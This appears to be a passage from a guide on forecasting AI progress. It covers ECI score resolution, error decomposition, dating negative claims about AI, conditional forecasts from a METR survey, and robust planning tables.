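A forecast question's resolution rule should allow for revisions to the index it uses. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* resolves using the most recent official scores at the end of the year, even if Epoch has changed its method. If the scores no longer mean the same thing, whoever settles the question can adjust them or declare the question ambiguous. The market's implied median for the score was about 172 in March and 174 in April.

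Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticises how the new method handles perfect scores. In the formula behind the index, a score of 100% would require infinite capability, so an analyst has to replace it with a slightly lower score. The choice of replacement matters because the log-odds are 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%.

METR's November report on Anthropic is further evidence for a faster rate, but it partly overlaps with the new record. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR had tested an early version of the model that became Fable 5.2. A forecaster who raises her estimate because of the report and again because of Fable's score is partly counting the same model twice.

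### Scoring the forecast in parts

In September 2027 the forecaster can check whether the result fell inside her interval, but she should also find out where any error came from. The European Central Bank did this after underestimating inflation. *Still fit for purpose?* (Ciccarelli and Kornprobst, 2026) explains that the bank's economists reran their projections with the actual energy prices, interest rates and exchange rates. The projections were still too low, so wrong assumptions about those inputs couldn't be the whole explanation. Large energy shocks had raised other prices more than the models allowed for.

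Suppose the best ECI score turns out to be 195, which is 7 points above the forecaster's original mean of 188. Rerunning her calculation from the corrected baseline of 169 gives 190, so the baseline accounts for 2 points of the error. The other 5 points come from faster progress than she expected, and only they are a reason to rethink her weights.

A forecast can also reach the wrong conclusion from mostly correct assumptions. In the early 2020s, Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI would match humans by comparing the growth of computing power with several guesses about how much would be needed. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of her disputed assumptions have held up, including that more computing power would drive progress. Yet her central date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. Someone who scored only the date might reject a mostly sound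 method.

### Claims that AI cannot do something

A claim such as "AI cannot do X" is hard to keep current because it doesn't specify a model or a test, and "AI" will include better models next month. Restating the claim with a date, a model and a test makes it easier to keep current.

In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) carried the headline "A board game AI can't master" about EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI learns from experience. A more durable version would be, "In July 2026, the models that Epoch AI had tested on EBR-bench struggled to learn from experience." That sentence will stay true after a model masters the game, and a reader in December can see from it what to look up before repeating the claim.

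Claims about people's abilities need the same treatment. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a finding from 3 December 2026 on whether American adults can recognise AI-generated images. They were right about 71% of the time for images from early versions of Midjourney, an image generator, but only 54% of the time for images from models released since 2025, which is close to guessing. Both figures are valid, but quoting 71% without naming the model gives the wrong impression of how well people recognise current AI images.

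Before repeating a negative claim about AI, a writer should look for counterexamples in the newest results on the test the claim is based on, in results on similar tests and in announcements of recent models. For example, someone checking the claim that language models can't control robots would find Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. It reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. This disproves the general claim, though a narrower one about physical robots or reliable performance might still be true.

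The choice of test can also change which model looks best. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra overall, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 79 to 75 on the same company's robotics test.

Failed attempts are weaker evidence that a model can't do a task than they seem. If a model fails all 20 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). A writer who has searched for a success without finding one should say that she had found none as of a specific date.

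### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. In the table of possible rises in the ECI, for example, the forecaster writes down in September what they will believe in December for each rise. Conditional forecasts can also show which observations would settle a disagreement.

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a pilot survey soon after the release of GPT-5. They asked ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, whom METR calls experts, to estimate the chance that AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029.

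METR defined progress as growth in effective compute, which accounts for both computing power and better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of the previous one, and better algorithms halve the computing power needed for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. The question was whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The table gives the median answers.

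| Condition | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition reduced the gap between the groups from 12 points to 2.5. Almost all of the change came from the superforecasters, so success on month-long projects would be informative for them but hardly at all for the experts. Neither group thought that beating humans on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would mean much, because many of them already expected it by 2027. A result that everyone expects can't change many minds unless it fails to happen.

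The forecasters should therefore also say what they would believe if the condition isn't met. Suppose a superforecaster gives the speed-up an 8% chance overall and an 18% chance if AI succeeds on month-long projects, and gives that success a 30% chance. To be consistent, she must give the speed-up a (8 − 0.3 × 18) / 0.7 = 3.7% chance if AI doesn't succeed. If that figure seems wrong to her, she should change at least one of the other three.

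Specifying conditions didn't settle every disagreement. The survey also asked about extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' median estimate was below 0.5% for every such event, and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups raised their estimates when asked to assume that progress had become three or ten times as fast, but they remained far apart. They disagreed about how AI affects the world, and measuring AI progress alone would not resolve that.

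The survey had 18 participants, and some of their answers were several orders of magnitude apart, so the medians could easily have been different. METR also found signs that participants understood the questions in different ways. The survey is better evidence that conditional questions can locate a disagreement than that any of its percentages is right.

Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions for another reason. A government that hears an event has a 20% chance of happening doesn't learn whether its own decisions would change that chance. It would learn more from two forecasts, one for each policy it is considering.

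### Planning when no forecast is reliable

A planner may have to act before anyone knows how fast AI will progress. She can look for a choice that works tolerably well at every plausible speed. Suppose a firm is deciding how to buy an AI system. The table shows the firm's estimates of the net benefit over three years, in thousands of dollars, with figures invented for this example.

| Choice | Slow progress | Steady progress | Doubled progress |
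|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year contract for today's model | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| One-year contracts, free to switch | 85 | 85 | 80 |
| Wait a year before buying | 50 | 60 | 75 |

One-year contracts are best at the steady and doubled rates, and if progress is slow they leave the firm only 15 worse off than the three-year contract would. The three-year contract could leave it 60 worse off than the best choice, and waiting could leave it 50 worse off. The three-year contract has a higher expected benefit than one-year contracts only if the chance of slow progress, p, is above 62.5%, where 15p = 25(1 − p). Any chance of doubled progress raises that threshold. The firm can therefore choose by judging whether slow progress is very likely, without a precise forecast.

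Sarma and colleagues similarly advise governments to plan as military planners do when they prepare for several possible conflicts without agreeing on how likely each one is. They add that different decisions should wait for different evidence. Retraining programmes can respond to changes in the labour market, for example, while security measures should follow what AI systems can do.

They also suggest agreeing in advance on events that would make a government reconsider its plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks without human help, or carrying out more than half of AI research. Such triggers need exact wording. The long software projects that Greenblatt had seen AI complete, for instance, had results that were easy to check. Unless officials specify the kind of project and the required success rate, they could argue for months about whether AI has met the condition.

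There may be no choice that works well at every speed of progress. Some decisions, such as building a power station for data centres, are hard to reverse, and preparing for rapid progress wastes money if progress is slow. The comparison can also mislead if the list of speeds is incomplete. The firm in the example might have overlooked a year in which progress stops.

### Costs and limits of the procedure

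Few claims are worth the time it takes to go through all eight steps. For a passing remark, a date, the name of the model and a quick search are usually enough. The full procedure makes sense when somebody will spend money based on the result or many people will rely on it.

The calculation can also look more precise than it is. The forecaster started with 40% on the doubled rate and updated to 71%. If she had started with 30%, she would have updated to 61%, and if she had started with 50%, to 78%. The mean is less sensitive, since changing the starting weight by 10 points moves the original forecast by only 1.5. She would do better to report "about 190, probably between 175 and 200" than a figure with a decimal place.

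Reacting to every release is also risky. If the forecaster had done her calculation on 9 November, using the corrected baseline and an error of 2 points, the weight on the doubled rate would have gone up to 55%, because the record had risen by 5 points in 67 days. By early December, with the record unchanged, the weight would have been 27%. It swings this much because the formula assumes a smooth rise, while records rise in steps and look most impressive on the day of a release. Frequent small updates helped forecasters of geopolitical events, but an AI forecaster should check that her updates don't simply follow the release calendar. She can keep to her review dates and make an exception only for the observations she named in advance.

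Corrections for past underestimates can come too late. Suppose a forecaster's last four forecasts were too low by 6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of that average is 10/√4 = 5 points, so chance could explain it. If she has since begun giving weight to a doubled rate of progress, she may also have corrected the mistake already, in which case adding 6 points would correct it twice.

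Progress could also slow. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that models without reasoning gained only about 6 points a year on the index. If the best score rose at that rate from 167, it would reach 173 in September 2027. The forecast of 188 would then be 15 points too high, and a forecaster who had added 6 points to correct for past underestimates would be 21 points too high.
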